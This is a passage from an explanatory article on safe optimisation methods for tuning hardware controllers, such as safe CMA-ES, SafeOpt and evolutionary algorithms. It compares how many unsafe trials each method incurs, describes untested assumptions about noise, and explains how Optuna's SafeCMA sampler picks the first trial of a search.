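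The third test compared safe CMA-ES with SafeOpt, using the first test's safety rule. The grid versions of SafeOpt took too long to compute as parameters were added, so the test included only the particle-swarm version. It made little progress on the ellipsoid and Rosenbrock functions because its GP could not model them accurately. Safe CMA-ES fits its GP in scaled coordinates, where a long, narrow valley becomes rounder. The test favoured this approach because safety and return were the same function, so a distribution adapted to one was also adapted to the other. Violation avoidance again had more unsafe trials, even after the researchers adjusted how strongly it favours draws near safe trials.

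Uchida and colleagues also started from favorable seeds. They drew settings at random from the whole range and kept ten safe ones. On a machine where half of the range is unsafe, finding seeds this way would take about ten unsafe trials. An engineer is more likely to have a few variations of one working controller, which provide little information about slopes further away.

### Evolutionary algorithms without a surrogate

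CMA-ES is an evolutionary algorithm. Such algorithms create new settings by changing and combining the better ones found so far. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) compared two of them, one that used violation avoidance and one that ignored safety, with four versions of SafeOpt. The tests used two functions of two parameters, with 100 trials per run and 20 runs per method.

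On the sphere function, where only the best 5% of the range was safe, violation avoidance performed much like the algorithm that ignored safety. Increasing the number of safe seeds from two to ten led to more unsafe trials for both evolutionary algorithms but fewer for three of the four SafeOpt versions. Kim and colleagues explain that the extra seeds made SafeOpt's surrogates more accurate, whereas the evolutionary algorithms used them to form a larger population that explored more widely.

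They also tested a budget of zero, where a run ended at its first unsafe trial. Violation avoidance then did much worse, especially on the second function, because its first failure usually came early. On the sphere function, only the two SafeOpt versions that received a Lipschitz constant reached the optimum efficiently.

The second function has four peaks, which in its hardest version were in separate safe regions. Without a budget for failures, the evolutionary algorithms could still find the highest peak if they started with seeds around two of the others, but the SafeOpt versions did not. Kim and colleagues credit the varied information in the seeds, but the layout of the function probably helped too. The two starting peaks are near (−2.9, 2.7) and (2.7, −2.9), and the highest is at (−2.9, −2.9). Both algorithms use *crossover*, which builds a new setting by taking each parameter from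 one of two parents, so a single crossover can land on the highest peak. On a machine whose gains interact, crossover would jump to an unknown setting, and these algorithms lack the backup policy that GoSafe has for such trials.

Kim and colleagues conclude that evolutionary algorithms are not safe optimizers in general but could become safe with a method that screens settings before the machine runs them. Two years later, Safe CMA-ES added this kind of screening.

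*Evolutionary Search in Lethal Environments*, an earlier simulation study by Allmendinger and Knowles, shows how wide exploration harms a search when failures are permanent. They imagine a team that tests control software on swallowable medical robots and loses a robot whenever the software makes it fail. Their searches started with 30 units and tuned 50 on/off settings. The table shows the average best score on an irregular test problem, where higher is better.

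| Search | Failures cost nothing | Each failure destroys a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit improves independently | 0.743 | 0.665 |
| All units copy the best setting, changing one switch | 0.721 | 0.710 |

Independent search was among the best methods when failures had no penalty, but it did much worse than the copying method when failures destroyed units. Crossover also lowered scores on this problem when failures were permanent. For a fixed total number of trials, Allmendinger and Knowles recommend building more units and testing each for fewer rounds.

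### On/off settings and the missing hardware tests

Safe CMA-ES handles only continuous parameters, such as gains. Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space*, extended the idea to parameters that are either on or off. Distance is the number of parameters that differ, and L is the largest change in safety that a surrogate predicts from flipping one parameter. If a trial's safety value is 3 above the threshold and L is 1, any setting that differs from that trial in up to three parameters counts as safe. When a draw differs in five, the program flips two of them back.

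The new method is more conservative than safe CMA-ES when data are scarce. Its correction depends on the number of switches, and with ten seeds and ten switches it multiplies the first estimate of L by about eight, compared with 1.26 in safe CMA-ES. But such a high L could rule out every setting except those already tried, so the program caps L to ensure that at least one safe trial has neighbours it may test, even if the uncapped value was correct.

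In tests with 10, 25 and 50 switches, the new method avoided unsafe trials, while two simpler methods often used up their allowance of 100 unsafe trials. However, the safety functions were easy to learn. Each was just the number of switches turned on in one group, so flipping any switch in the group changed the function's value by exactly 1, and the surrogate could represent this perfectly.

Neither version has been tested on a real machine, and both studies used noise-free measurements. As with LoSBO, a measurement that made a trial look safer than it is would make its ball too large. In safe CMA-ES, noise can also make the balls too small, because the method mistakes random differences between neighbouring trials for slope and raises its estimate of L. This problem gets worse as the search narrows, because the true differences between trials shrink but the noise does not.

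The method also assumes that safety changes continuously and that an unsafe trial still returns a score. A walking robot that falls may break both assumptions. Uchida and colleagues leave realistic problems and sudden jumps in safety to future work. The number of trials is another obstacle. At 30 seconds each, the 1,000 trials in the first test would take more than eight hours, and the 50,000 in the second would take about 17 days.

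Engineers can already run safe CMA-ES through Optuna, a widely used program for tuning parameters. According to the documentation for Optuna's *SafeCMA Sampler*, last updated in January 2026, a separate sampler chooses the settings for the first trial of every search, and it draws them at random unless the user picks a different sampler. The safe seeds don't protect that trial, so an engineer working on hardware would have to make sure that it uses a setting already known to be safe.
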